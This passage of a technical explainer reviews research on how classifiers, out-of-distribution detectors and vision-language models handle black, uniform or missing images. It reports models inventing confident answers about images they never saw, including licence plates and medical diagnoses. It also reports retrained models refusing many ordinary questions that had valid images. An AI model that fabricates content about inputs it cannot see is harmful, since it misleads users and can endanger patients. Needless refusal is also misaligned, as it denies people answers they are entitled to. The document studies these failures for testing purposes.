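Pixel values range from 0 to 1 after division by 255, so an image cannot be scaled by an unlimited α. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. For example, multiplying a white image by 0.5 gives middle grey, and multiplying it by 0 gives black. All the shades of grey are on the line from black to white, but the theorem concerns the continuation of that line beyond white.

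Black is the origin in these units, so scaling leaves it unchanged. The theorem excludes it because v_k·x is zero for every class. In normalised units, black is (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), and scaling turns it into values darker than black, which no image file can contain. In either case, the theorem does not predict the confidence on a black image. The theorem covers ResNet-50 but not vision transformers or ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, because these also use operations that are not linear within a region.

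Hein and colleagues found high confidence within the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. They trained small networks on four sets of small pictures, then multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then clipped the scaled pictures back to the valid range, and 99.9% of the clipped pictures still received more than 95% confidence. With an α of 8.1, about two thirds of the pixels in a clipped picture are pure white and the rest are coloured specks. A mostly white picture can therefore receive very high confidence, but this does not establish what happens on a plain white image, because they chose α to raise the confidence.

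Hein and colleagues also changed the training so that half of each batch was smoothed noise and the loss penalised the network for being confident about it. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on new noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, while its error on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.87%. A developer who expects covered lenses could add uniform images to the noise, although Hein and colleagues did not test this.

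### Outputs that approach a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a tendency in the opposite direction. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often moved towards the same constant. That constant was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer a network could give without looking at the input:

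f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here y_i are the N training labels and L is the loss that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar in size, so f* gives each a probability of about 0.1%. An output close to f* has very low confidence.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small separate model to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant that this model did no better than chance, and 1 meant that it could always tell the two sets apart. The main network's outputs came closer to f* as the score rose. This pattern appeared for images and text, with three losses, and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

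Kang and colleagues traced the effect in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, heavily rotated or noisy pictures produced smaller signals than ordinary pictures because their features aligned less well with the learned weights. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then determined most of the output. The output they calculated for a zero signal at a late layer was close to f*.

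A uniform image seems likely to show this effect, since the classifier's edge filters output only their biases from the first layer onwards. The classifier would then have low confidence on a black image. However, the evidence for the mechanism comes from other images, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial examples, and they do not claim to know exactly when the tendency holds.

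Kang and colleagues' result does not contradict the theorem, which describes inputs that grow without limit. They tested pictures with ordinary pixel values that differed from the training data in content or style.

Kang and colleagues also used this tendency to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible response instead of class probabilities: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is lower than the reward for abstaining, so a network whose outputs approach the averages abstains. As they added noise to photographs of cars, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier never did. They expect specialised abstention methods to perform better, but the experiment shows that the choice of loss affects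 what a network does when its input contains little information.

### Seventeen simple tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested OOD detectors on black, white and grey images. Alongside NINCO, their set of 5,879 photographs that contain no ImageNet objects, they published 17 "unit tests" of 400 synthetic images each. Four tests use uniform images: black, white, random shades of grey and random colours. The others include stripes, blobs, photographs with shuffled pixels, and several kinds of noise.

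A detector fails a unit test if its false positive rate exceeds 10% at a 95% true positive rate, and Bitterwolf and colleagues expect a good detector to pass every test. They count the failed tests instead of averaging the false positive rates because an average could hide a complete failure on black images.

They combined 11 detection methods with a wide range of networks. Four of the methods are enough to show the main pattern.

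**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)**, the baseline, is the confidence itself.

**Mahalanobis distance** compares an image's internal features h with the average features μ_c of the training photographs in each class c:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how features vary around their class averages. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where photographs vary little. For example, a deviation of 2 contributes 2²/4 = 1 to the distance if the variance in that direction is 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 if the variance is 0.25. Because of the minus sign, images close to some class get a high score.

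**ViM**, or virtual-logit matching, finds the directions in which the training features vary most and treats anything outside them as a sign of an unfamiliar image. It shifts the features by a fixed amount, removes the part that lies along the main directions and measures the length of the remainder r. It then adds an extra logit,

o₀ = α‖r‖

The factor α scales this extra logit to match, on average, the largest ordinary logit of a training photograph. Softmax then runs over all 1,001 logits, and the detector rejects the image if the extra logit's probability is too high.

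The **cosine similarity** score is the cosine of the smallest angle between an image's feature vector and any class average. It is 1 when the features point in the same direction as a class average and 0 when they are at right angles to the nearest one. The length of the feature vector does not affect the score.

The following table gives the percentage of images that each detector wrongly accepted. ViT is a vision transformer. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with almost 22,000 classes.

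| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Random colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
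| ConvNeXt, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MSP rejected every black, white and grey image on all three networks. ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them on both versions of ConvNeXt. A system that used either of these two scores to screen ConvNeXt's inputs would pass black frames on for classification.

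The values for black and white are all 0 or 100 because the 400 files in each test become the same tensor. Grey can produce intermediate values because the shades differ. On the ViT, ViM accepted white, rejected black and accepted 184 of the 400 greys. This would fit a boundary near middle grey with the lighter shades accepted, although the totals alone do not prove it.

Testing random colours is not a substitute for testing grey. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted only 11 of 400 random colours, which counts as a pass, but it accepted every shade of grey. A random colour rarely has three nearly equal channels, so a tester who used only random colours would probably have missed the failure. Black, white and grey are also the uniform images a faulty camera is most likely to produce.

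MSP was less successful on striped images, accepting 60.5% of them on the ConvNeXt without pretraining. Stripes have edges, so more of the network's filters respond to them than to a uniform image. The zeros in the table apply only at the chosen threshold. They mean that confidence on the uniform images was below that of at least 95% of normal inputs, but it could still have been well above 0.1%. An operator who lowers the threshold to reject fewer ordinary photographs has to test the uniform images again.

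The failures were also common on networks other than these three. ViM and Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of 26 networks, while cosine similarity did so on seven. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, on black, white and grey images, the feature-based methods that did worst on the unit tests were trustworthy with only a few kinds of pretrained network, including some vision transformers.

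Replacing these scores with MSP everywhere would be a poor solution, because MSP is often worse on photographs of unfamiliar objects. On the ViT in the table, MSP wrongly accepted an average of 51.9% of the images in each NINCO class, compared with 27.5% for Mahalanobis distance. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, MSP accepted 47.2% and ViM 41.5%. A detector that is good at rejecting unfamiliar animals and food can evidently still accept a black image.

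### Why a distance score accepts a blank

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes the failures of Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vector, ‖h‖. Images with little variation in colour often cause only small activations in a network, so their feature vectors are short. On many networks, an image with a short feature vector receives a high Mahalanobis score whether or not it contains a known class.

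The cause is the shared covariance matrix. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of every class scatter around the class average in the same way. Müller and Hein examined SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, and found that the lengths of its feature vectors varied widely, both within and between classes. If the assumption held, the vectors in any one class would all have nearly the same length.

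An invented network with two features and two equally common classes shows how this lets a blank image through. Goldfish photographs have average features of (10, 0) and a standard deviation of 3 in each direction. Tench photographs have average features of (2, 2) and a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared variance is the average of 9 and 0.25, or 4.625. Suppose a black image produces the features (−0.3, 0.1).

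The squared distance from the black image to the tench average is 2.3² + 1.9² = 8.9, and dividing by the shared variance of 4.625 gives 1.9. A goldfish photograph has an average distance of (9 + 9) / 4.625 = 3.9 from its own class average, so the black image seems more typical than many real goldfish. With the tench's own variance of 0.25, the distance would be 35.6 and the detector could easily reject the image. The widely scattered goldfish features inflate the shared variance, which makes the black image look much more typical of a tench than it is.

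Müller and Hein tested this explanation by changing the length of the features of OOD images while keeping their direction the same. Longer features made the images easier to detect, and shorter ones made them harder to detect. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because only the length changed.

Short features may also explain why MSP does well on the same images. If the features are close to zero, the logits depend mostly on the final layer's biases, and under the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe, this spreads the probability across classes. Short features would then lower the confidence while bringing the image closer to a class average in Mahalanobis distance. This account combines two separate studies and may not hold for every network. Müller and Hein note that OOD images do not always have shorter features than normal ones.

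ViM probably fails for a similar reason, since it also measures a length. Suppose an ordinary photograph has a top logit of 12, an extra logit of 12 and 999 other logits at zero. The extra logit receives a probability of about 50%. If a blank image has 1,000 logits at zero and a short remainder that gives an extra logit of only 2, the probability is e² / (1,000 + e²), or 0.7%. ViM would then rate the blank image as far more normal than the photograph. This explanation of ViM is less certain because Müller and Hein's analysis concerns Mahalanobis distance.

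### Mahalanobis++

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose is to divide each feature vector by its length before calculating any distance:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The method, called Mahalanobis++, requires new class averages and a new covariance matrix, both calculated from normalised training features, but the network does not need to be retrained. Normalising these features is different from normalising pixel values during preprocessing.

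In the invented example, the black image's features become (−0.95, 0.32), while the class averages point towards (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The black image is 117 degrees from the nearer class, tench. Typical photographs of either class are within roughly 20 degrees of their own average, so the black image is now far from both. Cosine similarity ignores length too, which fits its good results on uniform images. Mahalanobis++ also accounts for how much the features usually vary in each direction.

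Müller and Hein ran the 17 unit tests on three networks and counted the failures before and after the change:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 | 0 |
| SwinV2 | 10 | 0 |
| ViT-CLIP | 14 | 0 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a successor to ConvNeXt, and ViT-CLIP is a vision transformer that was first trained on captioned images. None of these networks is in the earlier table, so the results do not directly show how the networks in that table would perform.

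A detector can pass a test with an FPR of up to 10%, so it may still accept some of the images. In the black and white tests, all 400 files give the same result, so a detector that passes has rejected every one. In the grey test, a detector could pass while accepting up to 40 of the 400 randomly shaded images. Running it on all 256 shades would show which ones it accepts.

Normalising the features usually improves detection of unfamiliar objects as well, unlike switching to MSP. It lowered SwinV2-B's FPR on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five sets of OOD photographs, it lowered the average FPR from 42.5% to 34.9%.

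Three of the 44 networks did slightly worse with normalisation. Two were vision transformers trained with carefully chosen image augmentation and weight regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied little, so normalisation had little to correct. For one of them, the average FPR rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. With such a network, it makes sense to compare both versions of the score before switching.

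Frames from a real covered lens are rarely perfectly uniform. The sensor adds faint noise, some light may leak in at the edges, and a few faulty pixels may stay bright. None of the 17 recipes adds faint noise to a black frame. The Gaussian-noise test, for instance, scatters pixel values around middle grey. A tester with access to the camera can also record frames with the lens covered at several exposure settings and run the detector on them. A check for any variation in pixel values can reject exactly uniform images before the network runs, whichever score the detector uses.

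## Blank images given to vision-language models

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and text as input and outputs text. When a camera's lens is covered, a VLM can report that the image is black, which no ImageNet classifier can do, but many VLMs describe a scene instead. In one test of nine models, the rate of made-up answers to questions about a black image ranged from 1% to 99% across models.

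### Answering in words

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder converts the image into a series of vectors, which the language model receives along with the question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and with *greedy decoding* the model picks the most probable one.

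A user can make a VLM act as a classifier by naming the classes in the question, as in "Is the fish in this picture a goldfish or a tench?" The model can answer that the image is black or blank, so it can abstain without a separate out-of-distribution detector. But the question also states that there is a fish and narrows the choice to two, which is information an ImageNet network never receives. People write about goldfish far more often than about tench, so "goldfish" is a sensible guess even without a picture.

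The wording of the question can also discourage abstaining. If it ends with "Reply with one word, goldfish or tench", a model can't report that the image is black without breaking the instruction.

Testers can check how a VLM responds without visual information in two ways. In a *black-image test*, the tester supplies an all-black picture, which the encoder converts into vectors as usual. In a *missing-image test*, the tester supplies only the question, so the language model receives no image vectors. The first test simulates a covered lens, and the second simulates a failed upload or a program that didn't attach the file. The model should abstain in both cases, but it can pass one test and fail the other.

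### Nine models and a black image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight VLMs the same 1,000 questions, giving 9,000 model-question pairs. Of the questions, 350 asked whether an object was present, 250 asked about positions, 250 required outside knowledge and 150 required counting. Each model answered the questions with the original photograph, a black image of the same size, random noise around middle grey, and an unrelated photograph containing none of the objects in the question.

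For the black image, they took three measurements. The first is how much more probable a statement such as "The image is completely black" becomes when the black image replaces the photograph:

LAD = max over a of [S(a | black, Q) − S(a | photo, Q)]

Here Q is the question, a is one of six fixed statements, and S is the statement's average log-probability per token. If S rises from −3.0 to −0.5, the gain is 2.5, which makes each token about e^2.5 = 12 times as probable on average. Hong and Quan's threshold is a gain of 1.5, or about a 4.5-fold increase.

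The next measurement is how far the probabilities of the answer's tokens move, using the KL divergence:

VNS = Σ P(t | photo, Q) · log [P(t | photo, Q) / P(t | black, Q)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens t, and the final score is the average of the largest 30% of the values across positions. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" when given the photograph. If it assigns 20% and 80% when given the black image, the divergence is 1.15, which is above the threshold of 1. If it assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.37, which is below the threshold.

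Finally, a separate language model judged whether the response refused or gave an answer about the supposed content. The three measurements lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | Statement of blankness gains enough probability | Answer probabilities move enough | Response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
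| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Invented answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refusal | 47.8% |

A language shortcut means the model produces nearly the same answer probabilities from the question alone. "Sycophancy" here covers cases in which the black image clearly affected the model but it still described content. The term usually means telling users what they want to hear, though nobody pressured the models here.

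For a tester who wants to know how often the models failed to abstain, 46.6% of the pairs is a better figure than the 28.1%. It includes the answers that the models invented in almost all cases of perceptual blindness and in 1,167 of the 1,672 language shortcuts. It also doesn't depend on the two thresholds, whereas raising the second threshold from 0.5 to 2 lowers the share of visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

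The average hides very large differences between models:

| Model | Invented answer, black (%) | Invented answer, noise (%) | Claimed absent objects, unrelated photograph (%) | Accuracy with the photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 73.5 |
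| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 15.1 | 72.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 69.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 71.3 |

A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicts how often it will invent an answer about a blank image. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are less than one point apart in accuracy, but Molmo2-4B invented an answer for nearly every black image and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for fewer than half. Results on black images don't predict results on noise either. Pixtral-12B did much better on noise than on black images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much worse.

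The two Qwen3-VL models met all the conditions for robust refusal in 92.7% and 98.0% of cases. Pixtral-12B met them in 8.1% of cases, and 71.8% of its cases were visual sycophancy. The black image affected Pixtral-12B, since statements that the image was blank gained 3.12 on average, twice the threshold. However, the model acknowledged the blank image in only two of 1,000 responses.

Hong and Quan also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations. For all nine models, it separated black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy. The difference between the two inputs therefore reaches the language model, but the model may not use it when choosing an answer.

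### Larger models of the same generation

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation commit to invented answers more often, and that a newer generation largely restores refusal. Their figures support the part about the newer generation better than the part about size:

| Models compared | Invented answer, black (%) | Visual sycophancy (%) | Robust refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
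| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B | 45.8 → 40.4 | 25.5 → 40.1 | 46.9 → 55.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 11B to 90B | 45.8 → 76.4 | 34.3 → 48.0 | 44.5 → 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B to 32B | 4.7 → 1.1 | 3.9 → 0.9 | 92.7 → 98.0 |

The number in each model's name is its number of weights in billions. In Qwen2.5-VL, visual sycophancy rose while invented answers became slightly less common. Both could happen because language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, and those cases moved into the other two categories. The larger model's answers depended more on the image, and it abstained somewhat more often. Llama was the only family in which the larger model invented more answers.

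The 72-billion- and 90-billion-parameter models differed from the smaller ones in more than size, because they ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Hong and Quan suggest that changes in the later stages of training explain the improvement in Qwen3-VL, but they could not separate the effect of these changes from that of other changes between model generations.

### The correction and what counts as a pass

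In earlier versions of their paper, Hong and Quan reported 75.9% visual sycophancy and 0.0% refusal. They assumed that any response to a black image was invented, because the image contains nothing to describe. They tested for refusal by comparing the probability of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal sentence.

The model's own response almost always wins this comparison (6,827 of 6,828 cases) because greedy decoding builds it from the most probable tokens. In 4,299 of these cases, the response was itself a refusal, such as one stating that the image was "completely black and contains no visible content". The old rule counted all these refusals as visual sycophancy.

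The current version uses the content of the response instead. Hong and Quan did not rerun any experiments, but several conclusions changed. Qwen3-VL-32B's share of visual sycophancy dropped from 98.9% to 0.9%. More accurate models, which had seemed more prone to visual sycophancy, now appear less prone to it.

A model should abstain when given a black image, so a test must count "the image is black" as a pass. If the scoring rule has no way to record a pass, any model will appear to fail completely. The earlier versions also reported that Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for only 1.1% of black images, which was a warning sign of this problem.

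Yes-or-no questions need a more careful scoring rule. When asked "Is there a dog in the picture?", a model may reply, "No, there is no dog; the image is completely black." Two people coded a sample of 150 responses without knowing the models or the categories. They agreed on about 20 robust refusals, of which about two thirds contained a direct answer like this one and nearly all acknowledged the problem with the image. Failing every response that contains "no" would therefore reject many good ones. A bare "no" is correct for a black frame, but the operator can't learn from it that the lens is covered. Asking "What breed is the dog?" avoids this problem, because any breed the model names would be wrong.

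The failure is also hard to spot in use. Of 25 sampled responses that Hong and Quan classed as visual sycophancy and on which the two people agreed, 20 answered directly, with no sign that the image was blank.

### A classifier with a "not enough information" class

A class for abstaining does not solve the problem by itself. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef used Llama 3.2 11B Vision as a three-class classifier in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025). The model received an image and a sentence, such as "the man is inside washing dishes", and had to answer "entailment" if the image supported the sentence, "contradiction" if it ruled the sentence out, and "neutral" if it did not contain enough information. For a black image, "neutral" is the natural way to abstain.

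They replaced the photographs with black images and ran the test with two orders of the class names in the prompt:

| Order of the classes | Image | Accuracy (%) | Answered "entailment" (%) | Answered "neutral" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, contradiction, neutral | Photograph | 44.5 | 57.1 | 33.4 |
| | Black | 36.0 | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| Contradiction, neutral, entailment | Photograph | 41.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
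| | Black | 36.9 | 90.0 | 8.8 |

The model chose "neutral" less often for black images than for photographs. By contrast, randomly cropping the photographs raised the share of "neutral" to 50.8% with the first order of classes.

Pitta and colleagues note that accuracy fell surprisingly little and conclude that the model makes limited use of the image. But the accuracy figures need careful interpretation because the labels describe the original photographs. A model that correctly answered "neutral" to every black image would score only 26%, while one that always answered "entailment" would score 35%. The model gave the expected answer for a black image in 14.7% or 8.8% of cases.

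When the prompt asked for explanations, the model described things that were not in the black images, such as a person standing at a sink for the sentence about washing dishes. Its explanations scored almost the same on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations with black images (0.871) as with photographs (0.866 and 0.869), so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the model used the picture. Each figure comes from a single run of one model.

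### Questions without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues made the missing-image test widely known in *Mirage* (2026). They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, which has 20 categories and 200 open-ended questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question to the models with no image and no hint that one was missing.

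The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. On average, they answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 judged the responses. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the number of a Texas licence plate it had not been shown. When three models were asked to identify the same non-existent celestial object, one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

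A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. A test therefore has to use the same interface and prompt as the finished system.

Invented findings can do particular harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, and falsely told it each time that an image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. If a skin photograph fails to upload, the model could therefore report melanoma.

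The most recent refusal counts, from October 2026, come from Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*. Their 1,300 questions concern two photographs of the same scene: how many objects it contains, whether the two views are consistent, and which of two objects is closer to a third. They repeated the test on four open-weight models without the photographs and counted explicit refusals:

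| Model | Counting (700) | Consistency (300) | Distance (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 300 | 293 |

Three of the four models never declined to answer. The prompts probably contributed, because they demanded a bare answer, such as "only one integer and no explanation". Refusal was still possible, since Gemma-4-31B refused almost every consistency and distance question under the same conditions. But it answered nearly all the counting questions, so it did not abstain reliably either.

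Qwen3-VL-32B refused 98% of the time in Hong and Quan's black-image test but never in this missing-image test. The tests differed in their prompts as well as their images, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Still, a good result on black images does not guarantee that a model will detect a failed upload.

Ranking Gemma-4-31B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. Without images, Gemma scored 0.0% on consistency because it refused every question. LLaVA scored 50.0% by answering "yes" every time, and it got the same score with the photographs.

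### Guessable questions and invented pictures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks without supplying the images or video frames. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy with the images and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. Three of the benchmarks give the following results for GPT-5.1:

| Benchmark | Subject | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Ratio (%) |
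|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medicine | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 |
| MMMU-Pro | University subjects | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 |

These scores do not measure how often the model would have abstained, because the prompts for these benchmarks required it to select exactly one answer. Random guessing also accounts for part of each score. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%, and subtracting this from both scores lowers the ratio from 71% to 57%. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them has a ratio of 67%, even though it gets no useful information from the questions.

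A model can, however, answer some questions from their text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It could only have used regularities in the wording, the answer options and the frequency of different findings. A VLM can use the same regularities, so its correct answers need not involve an imagined picture.

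Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that models may produce these answers in two ways. A model may rely on the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answer from that. They trained simple classifiers to detect mirage-like answers from a model's activations. The classifiers worked best on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few clues to the answer, which the researchers take as a sign of the second process.

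The paper presents the distinction as a hypothesis, and its labels are open to doubt. It calls an answer mirage-like if the model responded much the same with and without the image. An answer of "no fracture" would meet this definition even if the model first guessed it correctly without the X-ray and then confirmed it from the X-ray.

Asadi and colleagues offer other evidence for two processes. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. If it had only been guessing before, asking it to guess should have made little difference. But the new prompt also asked for reasons, which may explain some of the drop, and the comparison covers only one model.

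To make a fairer benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Not all of the removed questions were guessable from their text. If three models chose independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The 15.4% is below chance because the only questions left were those that all three models had answered wrongly without the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing the three models, not for measuring absolute ability.

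A test for invention works better with a question whose answer cannot be inferred from the text, such as the number on a licence plate, because any specific answer must then be invented. If the answer can be guessed, a correct response without the image does not show whether the model inferred it from the text or made it up.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way VLMs learn. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The extra penalty for ignoring the image altogether is

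I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once the image V is known too. Suppose training photographs show yellow bananas 95% of the time and green ones 5%. For a question about the banana's colour, ignoring the picture costs only 0.20. With equal numbers of each it would cost 0.69. Ordinary training data also contain no black or mismatched images, so training never penalises an invented answer to one.

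The TIDE method has two stages. The first trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. For example, the two wrong images for a question about a chest X-ray might be another patient's X-ray and a photograph of a street sign. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given any of the other three.

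Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the black and wrong images before training, and to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample found that the automatic judge reported too many unsupported answers.

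For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field. It fell only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, which are much harder to recognise as wrong than black images.

The training also makes the model refuse more ordinary questions with the correct image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four runs, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%, but refused 44.3% of questions with the correct image, and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. Adjusting the probability of the first word of a refusal after training can recover some of the lost answers, but it also leads to more unsupported ones.

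Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different selections of images, using only the second stage, to find out which ones mattered:

| Images used in training | Unsupported answer, black (%) | Wrong, same field (%) | Wrong, other field (%) | Correct image refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
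| Correct and black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

After fine-tuning on correct images alone, the model answered questions about every black image instead of refusing. A developer who fine-tunes a VLM on ordinary examples for a new task should therefore repeat the black-image test afterwards. Adding black images to the training data fixed the problem without making the model refuse any correct images, but the model still answered nearly all questions about wrong images. It began refusing some correct images only when wrong images were added to the training data.

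Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images did not work either, and the overall rate of unsupported answers was still 77.3%. Prompting the untrained model to abstain when necessary lowered the rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused to answer for 38.0% of correct images. The fully trained model also refused more often as photographs became blurrier. Its refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, although a mildly blurred photograph may still show enough to answer the question.

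TIDE's blank input is a black image, so these results apply to a covered lens but not necessarily to a failed upload. If the only concern is black frames, checking pixel values takes much less work than retraining. Retraining is more useful for wrong images, because their pixel values are normal.

Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to photographs over its responses to black images. Afterwards, it invented answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. They attribute the increase to the model learning the preferred text without making better use of the image. But they had chosen the training examples with their old rule, which counted refusals as invented answers. In their 1,000 test questions, about two thirds of the cases the rule selected for this model were refusals. If the training examples were similar, most of the responses the model learned to avoid were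 correct refusals.

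## Images larger than those the classifier was trained on

A classifier's pipeline usually shrinks a large photograph to the size used in training. The network then receives a tensor of the normal size, but shrinking and cropping can remove details needed to classify the image. If somebody changes the resizing step to keep more detail, the network receives a larger tensor than any it received in training. Errors in these two cases have different causes and remedies.

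### What shrinking and cropping remove

The standard ResNet-50 pipeline resizes an image's shorter side to 256 pixels, so a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels becomes 384 by 256. The pipeline then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels and discards about half of the picture. In the original photograph, the discarded area is a strip 1,250 pixels wide on the left and right and 250 pixels high at the top and bottom. If a goldfish is entirely within one of the side strips, the network receives none of its pixels.

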